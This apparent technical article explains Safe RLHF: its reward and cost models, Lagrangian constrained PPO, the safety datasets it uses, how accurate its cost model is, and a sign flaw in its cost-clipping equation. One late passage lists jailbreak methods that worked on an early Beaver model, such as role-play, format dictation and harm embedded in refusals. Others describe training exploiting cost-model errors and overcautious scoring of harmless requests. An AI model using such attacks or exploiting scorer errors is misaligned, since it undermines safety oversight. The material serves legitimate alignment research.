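# Constrained PPO-style fine-tuning of language models for safety

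## Background: fine-tuning a language model under a limit on harm

Constrained safety fine-tuning methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm below a set limit. They start from a model that already follows instructions and adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm makes the better-graded ones more likely. These methods use two scorers. A reward model gives each response a score r for helpfulness, and a cost model gives it a score c for harmfulness, which is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, set out the standard form of this approach.

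The Safe RLHF team's motivating example is a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. Response A declines, saying it gives no advice on illegal activities. Response B explains that the pursuit takes planning, patience and a strong mental state, and starts to give the steps. Anyone ranking the two for helpfulness puts B first, because it does more of what the user asked and is better structured, but anyone ranking them for harmlessness puts A first. In its conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), the team captions A "Safe but Helpless" and B "Unsafe but Helpful". If a developer collects only one overall ranking, the people doing the ranking or whoever writes their instructions must decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness takes priority.

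### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safe RLHF adds a constraint on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It follows the version of RLHF that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This version begins with supervised training. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

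Then comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one response beat another. The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number instead of a next word. Training fits those numbers to the pairs under an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that people prefer A to B on a prompt x to the difference between the two scores:

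P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the choice people made, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero themselves, shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The position of zero hardly matters for a reward but matters a lot for a limit on harm, so the cost model's training loss has an extra term.

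In the last stage the model answers fresh prompts and the reward model scores each finished answer. Left to itself, this process tends to over-optimise: the model drifts towards responses that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues countered the drift with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They kept a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, the reference model π_ref, and charged the trained model π for every token (a word or piece of a word):

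charge for a token = β × log(probability under π / probability under π_ref)

If the reference model gives a token probability 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.4, the penalty for that token is β times the logarithm of their ratio, 2. That logarithm is about 0.69, so with β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, the penalty is about 0.07. A token that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead. The total penalty per response, averaged over the trained model's own responses, is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative. Ordinary RLHF maximises average reward minus this average penalty.

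### The clipped update

InstructGPT and Safe RLHF both use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to change the model's probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for simulated robots and video games. PPO samples a batch of behaviour, takes several optimisation steps on it, then discards it and samples again. Reusing a batch saves computation, but unless something limits them, the repeated steps can change the model far too much.

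The update uses two quantities for each sampled token, the advantage and the probability ratio. The advantage, A, is how much better the token turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which predicts the response's final score from the prompt and the text so far. If the prediction rises from 1.0 before a token to 1.3 after it, the token looks about 0.3 better than expected. The usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation, adds the changes at later tokens to this one, with shrinking weights. The probability ratio, ρ, is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Every ratio is 1 when training on a batch begins.

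PPO maximises the average, over sampled tokens, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with advantage +2. As its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, its term rises from 2 to 2.4. At a ratio of 1.5 the unclipped product would be 3, but the clipped one is still 2.4 and the formula takes the smaller, so there is nothing further to gain from making the token more likely.

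For a token with advantage −2, lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.8 improves the term from −2 to −1.6. Lowering it further brings no more improvement. At 0.5, the unclipped product is −1 and the clipped one is still −1.6, and the formula again takes the smaller. Clipping does not limit the term when the ratio moves in the wrong direction. If the ratio rises to 1.5, the term is −3, and the full gradient toward lowering the ratio remains.

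In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty in place of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. These results explain why people adopted clipping, but they are weak evidence about language models because the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Clipping also does not cap how far the model moves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to move, not the ratio itself, and that it is neither a hard boundary nor a safety guarantee. Clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty used in language-model fine-tuning, but it compares the model with its own state one batch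 earlier, whereas that penalty compares the model with a reference model that stays fixed throughout the run.

### Adding a limit on cost

The constrained version keeps all of this machinery and adds one line to the problem:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

Here y is the model's response to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and responses, and b is the cost budget, the highest average cost the trained model may have. Safe RLHF writes the budget as −d and leaves the KL term out of the stated problem but includes it in training. Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter constraint, that every response must have a cost of at most zero. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used the expected-cost constraint above instead.

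Reinforcement learning maximises a score and has no direct way to obey a side condition. The standard remedy is to put a price on cost. Training maximises reward minus the price times the cost, raises the price while average cost is over budget, and lowers it once cost is under. The price is the multiplier, λ, and the expression that contains it is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ (E[c] − b), with λ ≥ 0

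The task is now to find the λ that minimizes the maximum of L over models. If a model is over budget, the last bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that model cannot be the solution. If a model is under budget, the bracket is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, where cost is not penalized.

A toy case shows why this can work. Leave the KL penalty aside, set the budget to 0, and suppose a model has only two ways to answer: frankly, with average reward 3 and cost 2, or cautiously, with reward 1 and cost −1. When λ is 0, frankness wins by 3 to 1. When λ is 1, caution wins by 2 to 1. The two tie at λ = 2/3, where each is worth 5/3. And 5/3 is exactly the best reward available within the budget, which the model gets by answering frankly one third of the time and cautiously otherwise. (One answer in three is then unsafe, though the average cost is 0.)

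Strong duality means that the lowest maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best reward that any model can reach within the budget. The usual requirement, Slater's condition, is that some available model stays strictly below the budget, as the cautious model does here.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds the best multiplier, in its setting, by one divided by the margin between the budget and the cost of such a policy. This suggests that a budget close to the lowest cost a model can reach may require a very large weight on cost.

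The theorem assumes that the search covers every possible policy. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that strong duality does not generally hold when the search is limited to policies that a set of parameters can express. In the toy case, a model unable to mix its two ways of answering could reach a reward of only 1 within the budget, rather than 5/3. A language model is such a parameterised policy, though a very flexible one. The theory therefore makes the method reasonable to try, but it does not guarantee that a given training run has found the best model within its budget.

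### From robot benchmarks to language models

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through states by taking actions and collects rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold that its expected total must not exceed. This framework predates the language-model work. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book and propose it as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents.

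They objected to the alternative, a single reward with a fixed penalty for danger, for two reasons. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty, so the designer learns only after training whether the penalty was too light (the agent is unsafe) or too heavy (it may learn nothing). Second, a fixed penalty ignores how safe the agent is during training. They added that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured danger no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that a threshold can express this point while a penalty does not.

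Ray and colleagues tested constrained methods in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, which they limited to an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. One method, PPO-Lagrangian, runs PPO on reward minus λ times cost and updates λ during training. Across 18 environments it came close to meeting the limit, with 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, but it earned only 24% of PPO's reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more complex algorithm that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, earned 78% of the reward with 59% of the excess. PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward with a four-legged robot. The team tuned settings by hand and warned against reading the scores as each algorithm's best.

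Ray and colleagues also addressed an objection that applies to language models: if designers get the cost function wrong, a constraint only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They replied that people could teach cost functions by the methods already used to teach reward functions. Safe RLHF did this four years later, and Dai and colleagues describe it as, to their knowledge, the first integration of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. While a simulator registers whether a robot touched an obstacle, the cost of a text is a neural network's estimate of what human annotators would think of it, so meeting the budget means only that the estimated cost is within the limit.

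### Why one preference label seemed inadequate

A cost model needs labels about harm alone, which earlier RLHF work had not always collected. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. They admitted that the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports separate data sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, two qualities that "often stand in opposition to each other". Models trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

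The Peking University group went further and had annotators judge the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, along with 361,903 pairs of comparisons for the two qualities. Safe RLHF adopted this scheme, in which an annotator first checks a response against 14 categories of harm, then ranks responses for each quality separately.

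To test whether separate labels for helpfulness and safety were worthwhile, Dai and colleagues had the first round of responses labelled again with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on that label, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers spot-checked the labels, their approval rate fell from at least 90% for the separate labels to below 80% for the single one. Ordinary PPO on the single label made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

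The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. The gaps are five to seven points, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time on a single ranking, more often than annotators agreed on either of the separate labels. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from ordinary customers, and its instructions told labellers which quality to favour, so an unresolved conflict between qualities may hurt agreement more than the use of a single label does. The Peking University team also found in early consultations that annotators could struggle to grasp "artificially decoupled" preferences, and it wrote two guides with examples to align their judgements with the researchers'.

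## The cost model: turning harm into a number

The cost model in Safe RLHF started as a copy of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters. Like a reward model, it outputs a single number. It is trained to match two kinds of human judgement about harm, yes-or-no labels and rankings.

### From annotator to label

Annotators first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, privacy violation, financial crime, adult content and controversial politics. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Ji and colleagues designed this scheme for BeaverTails. They wanted annotators to judge the pair as a whole, because a good answer can neutralise the risk in a question. For example, a pair whose question asks how to steal from a grocery store can be safe if the answer says that theft is illegal and has serious consequences.

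The annotator then sees several responses to the same prompt, each with its safety label, and ranks them twice, first for helpfulness, ignoring harm, and then for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every response labeled safe must rank above every response labeled unsafe. Annotators who think a label is wrong can flag it for the research team.

Annotators agree much more often on whether a response is safe than on which of two responses is better. In the larger release of BeaverTails, they agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe, but only 62.39% of the time on which response was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Guessing would give about 50% on a comparison. Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately does not reliably increase agreement, since agreement on the BeaverTails rankings was about as low as the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues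 found for a single overall preference.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

The safety labels in BeaverTails cover 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and about three annotators labelled each pair. Of the labels, 55.36% are "unsafe". Most of the questions come from red-teaming, in which people write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The answers in an initial release of about 30,000 pairs averaged 61 words and came from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. A cost model trained on that release has therefore learned mostly from one small model's short answers to red-teaming questions.

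The Peking University group later published a successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), with 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs, 166,800 comparisons, and 19 categories of harm instead of 14. They also graded each unsafe pair by severity. Minor harm is slight and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm calls for the government or professionals to intervene. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. For drugs, the examples are possessing a very small amount (minor), organised street dealing (moderate), and large-scale international smuggling (severe).

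The cost model's loss uses only the safe/unsafe label and the ranking, not these severity grades. The team used the grades for a separate moderation classifier, which told safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy but was weaker on severity, finding 47% of the minor cases and 64% of the severe ones.

GPT-4 recommended labels and gave reasons, annotators made the final decision, and GPT-4 then did the first quality check on finished batches. The team reports that GPT-4 agreed with annotators 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 86.2%. Some of that agreement may come from annotators having seen its recommendations. In this dataset, a language-model judge affects the cost indirectly, through the labels. Developers can also do without learned rankings. Ji and colleagues mention in BeaverTails that OpenAI used rule-based reward models for safety in GPT-4.

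Annotators do not always judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In a sample case from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response recommends an intermediary and disguised payments, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests hiring a lawyer. Annotators preferred the lawful answer on both harmlessness and helpfulness, although they were supposed to ignore harm when judging helpfulness. One case does not show how common this is, and there is contrary evidence from BeaverTails, where the reward scores had no significant correlation with the safety label.

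### The loss and its zero point

Take a pair of responses in which annotators ranked A as more harmful than B. Let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model's loss on that pair is

−log σ(c_A − c_B) − log σ(s_A × c_A) − log σ(s_B × c_B)

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The ranking term comes first. It is the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains a reward model, except that the "winner" is the more harmful response. The other two terms are classification terms, which penalise a negative score on an unsafe response and a positive score on a safe one. (The equation printed in PKU-SafeRLHF leaves out the ranking term. Its text describes the loss as an amended pairwise comparison, so the omission looks like a slip.)

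Suppose A is unsafe with a cost of 2 and B is safe with a cost of −1. The ranking term is about 0.05, the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.05 because it depends only on their difference. But B, a safe response, now has a cost of 2, so its classification term rises to 2.13 and the loss rises to 2.18. The classification terms therefore fix the position of the scale, which the ranking term alone would leave arbitrary.

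Dai and colleagues explain the classification terms by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a real response with cost c is more harmful than this one is σ(c − 0), or σ(c). An unsafe label then works like a judgment that the real response is more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe label like a judgment that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, since the formula uses only its cost. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the real response is more harmful than the borderline one, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

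Without this zero, every score could shift by the same amount. That would make no difference under a fixed weight on cost, but under a budget it could make a harmless model look far over the limit and drive the multiplier up. The zero also has to be the same for every prompt. Annotators only rank responses to the same prompt, so the ranking term would not change if a cost model added 5 to the score of every answer about medicine and subtracted 5 from the score of every answer about cooking. The constraint's average over all prompts would then depend on the mix of topics. The classification terms prevent this by applying one threshold to every prompt.

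There is some evidence that the cost model's zero is in the right place. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual answers, with grades of 3 or lower meaning unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the human boundary. Individual answers varied visibly around this trend, so it supports relying on average costs more than on the score of a single response.

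### How accurate the score is

Dai and colleagues ran Safe RLHF in three rounds. In each round, they collected responses from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained a new reward model and cost model, and ran the constrained fine-tuning. They tested each cost model on held-out data from its round, and also trained a unified cost model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

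| Cost model's task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling safe from unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Picking the more harmful of two | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

The ranking accuracy is not as poor as it looks. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, each of them is right about 79% of the time, so even a perfect scorer could match only about 79% of their rankings.

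The 11-point fall in classification accuracy after the first round matters more, because a cost model scores material like that in the later rounds for most of a training run. Dai and colleagues do not explain the fall, but from the second round on they added prompts that their own researchers had written to break the latest model. The responses also came from a model that had already gone through safety training, so obvious harm was probably rarer and borderline cases more common.

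An error rate of about 15% can make the constraint penalize more safe responses than unsafe ones. The team does not report how the errors divide between safe and unsafe responses, but suppose they are equally likely on both. Of 1,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, the cost model would then give negative scores to 15 unsafe responses and positive scores to 135 safe ones. Training would push against those 135 safe responses as well as the 85 unsafe ones scored correctly. A developer who looked only at the average cost could not see either kind of mistake.

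Over-optimisation can also make the cost model's errors more frequent. If the cost model mistakenly gives a low cost to some style of harmful answer, training will make that style more common. The cost model can then misjudge a larger share of the finished model's responses than of the test data, which date from before the fine-tuning. Collecting new labels in every round partly helps, because annotators see what the model learned to write in the previous round.

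### Whether the rankings and the separate labels help

A simpler design uses a safety classifier's output as the cost. Ji and colleagues tried this in BeaverTails with 14 classifiers, one per category of harm, and took either the average or the highest of their probabilities. They also trained a model with PPO on a single ranking that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

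| Training signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: reward model and cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities as cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities as cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One mixed ranking, PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Averaging does badly because it dilutes harm that is confined to one category. A response that is certainly harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13 gets a cost of only 1/14, or about 0.07. Ji and colleagues add that the number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. Taking the highest probability avoids the dilution, but it barely distinguishes among clearly harmful responses, so it gives little guidance for training the model to make them less harmful. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test with the raw output of a safety classifier and also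 found that it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did.

These tests favour a cost model that learns from rankings, but the 14 classifiers are not the strongest alternative. A fairer comparison would be with a single classifier trained on the overall safe/unsafe label, which is the same as training with the cost loss minus its ranking term.

The model trained on a mixed ranking had neither separate labels nor a constraint, so the comparison with it changes two things at once. That model trailed by 20 points in helpfulness and 14 in harmlessness. Ji and colleagues later repeated the comparison on newer data, PKU-SafeRLHF, training three generations of Alpaca on either a single preference or separate ones. Compared with a single preference, separate preferences with the Lagrangian method raised the win rate over the starting model by 3 to 6 points in helpfulness. In harmlessness,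 the gain was 0.4 points for the oldest model and between 5 and 6 for the other two. Separate preferences still did better, but the well-annotated single preference came much closer than the mixed ranking had in the first experiment.

### Correct signs, wrong sizes

A cost model can rank every response correctly and give each the right sign, yet still make a violated constraint appear to be met. Suppose nine of ten responses have a true cost of −1 and the tenth, which is very harmful, has a true cost of 12. The average is 0.3, which is over a budget of zero. If the cost model scores the tenth response at 3 instead of 12, the ranking and signs are still correct, but the average falls to −0.6 and appears to be within budget.

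Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that Bradley-Terry training tends to produce this error because it learns the order of costs, whereas an expected-cost constraint depends on their absolute size. They find that the learned costs are distributed too symmetrically when true costs have a long tail of rare and very bad outcomes. The loss in Safe RLHF makes this plausible. For an unsafe response, the gradient from the classification term raises the predicted cost, but it shrinks to 12% of its maximum at a cost of 2 and below 1% at a cost of 5, so the label has almost no further effect on the cost of a response already scored as clearly unsafe.

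Their remedy is a "dead zone", which replaces log σ(c) with log σ(c − δ) for unsafe responses, where δ is a positive number, so that training pushes those scores above δ rather than just above zero. They prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, unsafe cases always end up with higher costs than under the original loss. This moves the costs in the right direction, but the proof does not show that the new costs are accurate, and too large a δ would overstate harm. They also base their case for long tails on control problems, in which one robot collision tends to lead to others. Text has no such chain of collisions, though the gap between minor and severe harm in PKU-SafeRLHF gives some reason to expect long tails there too.

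### Safe responses with positive costs

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) claims that the rankings themselves can push a safe response's cost above zero, which counts as unsafe. In its example, one very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consider a second safe response slightly more harmful. The ranking term pulls the second response's cost up, and its safe label pulls it down. A set of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. The paper calculates that if every comparison pulls the second response's cost up, the training loss is lowest when that cost is about 0.1.

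That result depends on how the labels are counted. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, every comparison includes the labels of both responses, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. The second response then has one term lowering its score for each term raising it, and its best score is −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and zero. Adding more comparisons of the same kind does not change that score. Ranking moves mildly imperfect answers closer to the threshold, where a small error can push them across it, but this example does not show that ranking causes them to be classified as unsafe.

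Pandit and colleagues' complaint that the cost model penalises alarming words is more persuasive. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock and is told that it takes a lockpick and that they should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response 0.80, on the unsafe side. It gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone obtain sensitive government data and warned that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". If refusals that name the danger score higher than vague ones, training will favour the vague ones.

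Pandit and colleagues' individual cases show that Safe RLHF's cost model is sensitive to alarming words, but their larger tests are a poor guide to how often this fault occurs. The cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless questions containing alarming words with truly harmful ones, it was right on only 32 prompts, a score of 0.07 compared with 0.89 for human judges. Sensitivity to keywords can't explain a score far below guessing, because a scorer with that fault should fail on the harmless prompts but do well on the harmful ones. Marking nearly everything as unsafe is also hard to reconcile with the 84% to 96% accuracy in Dai and colleagues' own tests. A difference in text format or threshold could explain the gap. Pandit and colleagues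 also had a competing cost model of their own, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples.

A refusal can also contain harmful content. When red-teamers asked Beaver-v1, the model from Safe RLHF's first round, for the ideal murder weapon, it declined, compared a concealed knife with a semiautomatic gun, and declined again. Dai and colleagues call this partial harmfulness and list three other kinds of attack that worked: role-play, requests for the advantages of something harmful, and instructions that dictate the wording or format of the answer. One prompt asked for a Python program that uses race to judge whether someone is a good government official, and Beaver-v1 wrote it. The team did not publish the costs of these responses, so it is unclear whether the cost model missed the harm or the fine-tuning failed to remove it. They used successful attacks to write prompts for the following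 rounds, so the cost model could learn from an attack only after it had succeeded. Beaver-v3 declined the published examples.

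## The clipped policy update with a reward and a cost

Ordinary PPO uses one score per response, whereas Safe RLHF uses two, one from the reward model and one from the cost model, and must combine them into a single update to the language model's token probabilities. The appendix to Dai and colleagues' paper gives the equations. Most of them adapt PPO sensibly, but the one that clips the cost is faulty if implemented as written.

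### One update, step by step

The model first answers a batch of prompts. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common than they would be under the model's own probabilities. This variety helps because training can favour one way of answering over another only if the model produces both.

The reward model and the cost model then read each finished response. Both scores go to the last token, and the earlier tokens get nothing from the scorers. The KL penalty applies to every token as usual. Write k for its value before multiplication by β. Each token then carries two signals:

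reward signal = r (last token only) − (β/2) × k

cost signal = c (last token only) + (β/2) × k

Half of the penalty lowers the reward and the other half raises the cost. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled loses about 0.035 of reward and gains about 0.035 of cost.

Two value functions, usually called critics, turn these signals into advantages. One predicts future reward and the other predicts future cost. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the next token starts the instructions instead of a refusal. If the cost critic's prediction rises from −1 to 1, the token has a cost advantage of about +2, meaning the response now looks two points more harmful than expected. If the reward critic's prediction doesn't change, the token's reward advantage is 0.

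PPO's clipped expression, applied once to the reward advantages and once to the cost advantages, gives two terms, M_r and M_c. The update maximises

(M_r − λ × M_c) / (1 + λ) − γ × supervised loss

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. When λ is 0, all the weight is on reward. When λ is 1, reward and cost get half each, and at 9, cost gets nine tenths. Without the division, a rise in λ would shift the balance towards cost and also make the whole update larger, which could destabilise training just when the model is over its cost limit.

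The supervised loss trains the model to reproduce the example answers in the Alpaca dataset, the 52,000 instructions on which the starting model had already trained. It is meant to keep the model from losing general abilities during training on reward and cost. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca because they had no access to LLaMA's original training text. They set the coefficient γ to 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, which gave reward and cost more influence in the later rounds. The supervised loss is not divided by 1 + λ. That division keeps the rest of the objective at a steady scale, so a change in λ does not make the supervised loss too weak or too dominant.

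All three rounds used the same clip range, ε = 0.1, half the value that worked best in Schulman and colleagues' robot tests. β was also constant, but each round used the previous round's finished model as its new reference. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the model moved within a round, but did not directly limit its distance from the original Alpaca after three rounds.

After each policy update, training adjusts λ according to a running average of the cost scores.

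### Six networks instead of four

Ordinary PPO for language models already needs a lot of memory. PaddleNLP's *RLHF*, a guide to training software modelled partly on the Peking University group's, lists four networks: the actor (the model being trained), the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic, for a total of six networks.

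Three of the six networks stay frozen (the reference, reward and cost models), and the other three are trained. If each network has seven billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 84 gigabytes, compared with 56 for ordinary PPO. The trained networks need several times more memory for gradients and optimiser state. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the same starting model with a similar set of networks on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. PaddleNLP can move frozen models and optimiser state out of GPU memory until training needs them, which saves memory but takes time.

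The second critic also has to be accurate. If it predicts costs badly, the cost advantages become noisy, and the model may learn to avoid tokens that did not make a response harmful.

### A KL penalty of constant strength

Splitting the KL penalty between reward and cost looks odd, since moving away from the reference model is neither unhelpful nor harmful in itself. The reason is the division by 1 + λ. Combine the two signals as the update does:

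[r − (β/2)k − λ(c + (β/2)k)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2)k

The two halves of the penalty add up to (1 + λ) × (β/2)k, and dividing by 1 + λ cancels the first factor. The penalty's strength is therefore β/2, or 0.05 in Safe RLHF, whatever the value of λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its strength would be β/(1 + λ), which would weaken as training put more weight on cost.

| Multiplier λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | KL strength, split | KL strength, all in the reward |
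|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

This derivation combines the reward and cost signals, but the algorithm combines their advantages. The two approaches are equivalent before clipping because generalized advantage estimation is linear. In the formula in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, from the documentation of the reinforcement-learning framework RLinf, each advantage is a weighted sum of rewards and differences between critic predictions. If the reward and cost sums use the same weights, subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage gives the advantage of the combined signal.

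Because Safe RLHF keeps the KL penalty constant as λ changes, the penalty grows relative to the reward as λ rises. The textbook Lagrangian is r − λc minus β times the KL term. Multiplying Safe RLHF's signal by 1 + λ, to put it on the same scale, gives r − λc minus (1 + λ) × β/2 times the KL term. The two agree only at λ = 1. If λ settles at 9, a run with β = 0.1 solves the constrained problem as if β were 0.5, and holds the model closer to the reference model than the stated β suggests. A developer therefore cannot know the effective β before training ends. This complicates comparison with a model trained on one combined reward, which may have a different KL penalty.

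In principle, the split also limits how hard training can push against harm, because the signal approaches −c − 0.05k as λ grows. This limit is loose, since lowering the average cost by one point then offsets a KL divergence of up to 20, which is a very large change in a model's behaviour.

Peng and colleagues put the full KL penalty into both signals, with β = 0.05. If reward and cost had equal scales, the cancellation would leave the penalty's strength at 0.05. But they scale the clipped reward term by 0.1 for the seven-billion-parameter model and the cost term by 1. These factors also multiply the KL penalty, so its strength again varies with λ.

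### Which side the clip acts on

PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products so that clipping limits only policy changes in the favoured direction. This works for a quantity that training should raise, such as the reward. Training should lower the cost, but Dai and colleagues' equation also takes the smaller product for the cost and then subtracts it.

The token that starts the lock-picking instructions has a reward advantage of 0 and a cost advantage of +2. With λ = 1, the combined advantage is (0 − 2)/2 = −1, so the token should become less likely. Suppose its probability ratio has instead risen to 1.3. This can happen because all prompts share the same network, so a step that helps elsewhere may accidentally make this token more likely. If training combines the advantages and then clips, the unclipped product is −1.3 and the clipped product is −1.1. The smaller is −1.3,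 which depends on the ratio, so the gradient lowers the token's probability.

In the printed formula, the two products for the cost are 2.6 and 2.2. The smaller, 2.2, uses the clipped ratio, so it does not change with the real ratio and its gradient is zero. The harmful token's own cost therefore does nothing to lower its probability, even though the token has become 30% more likely.

If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, combining the reward and cost first gives products of −0.7 and −0.9. The smaller is −0.9, which is constant, so training stops lowering the token's probability, as PPO intends. The printed formula instead takes the smaller of 1.4 and 1.8. That is 1.4, which still depends on the ratio, so the clip doesn't stop training from lowering the probability further.

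The table gives the slope of the objective as the ratio increases. A negative slope pushes the token's probability down.

| Probability ratio | Combine advantages, then clip | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.3 | −1 | 0 |

Tokens that make a response safer than expected have the same problem in reverse. If the first word of a refusal has a cost advantage of −2, the printed formula would keep raising that word's probability, unrestrained by the clip, and would not restore it if it had fallen too far. Only the KL penalty and the supervised loss would counteract these changes.

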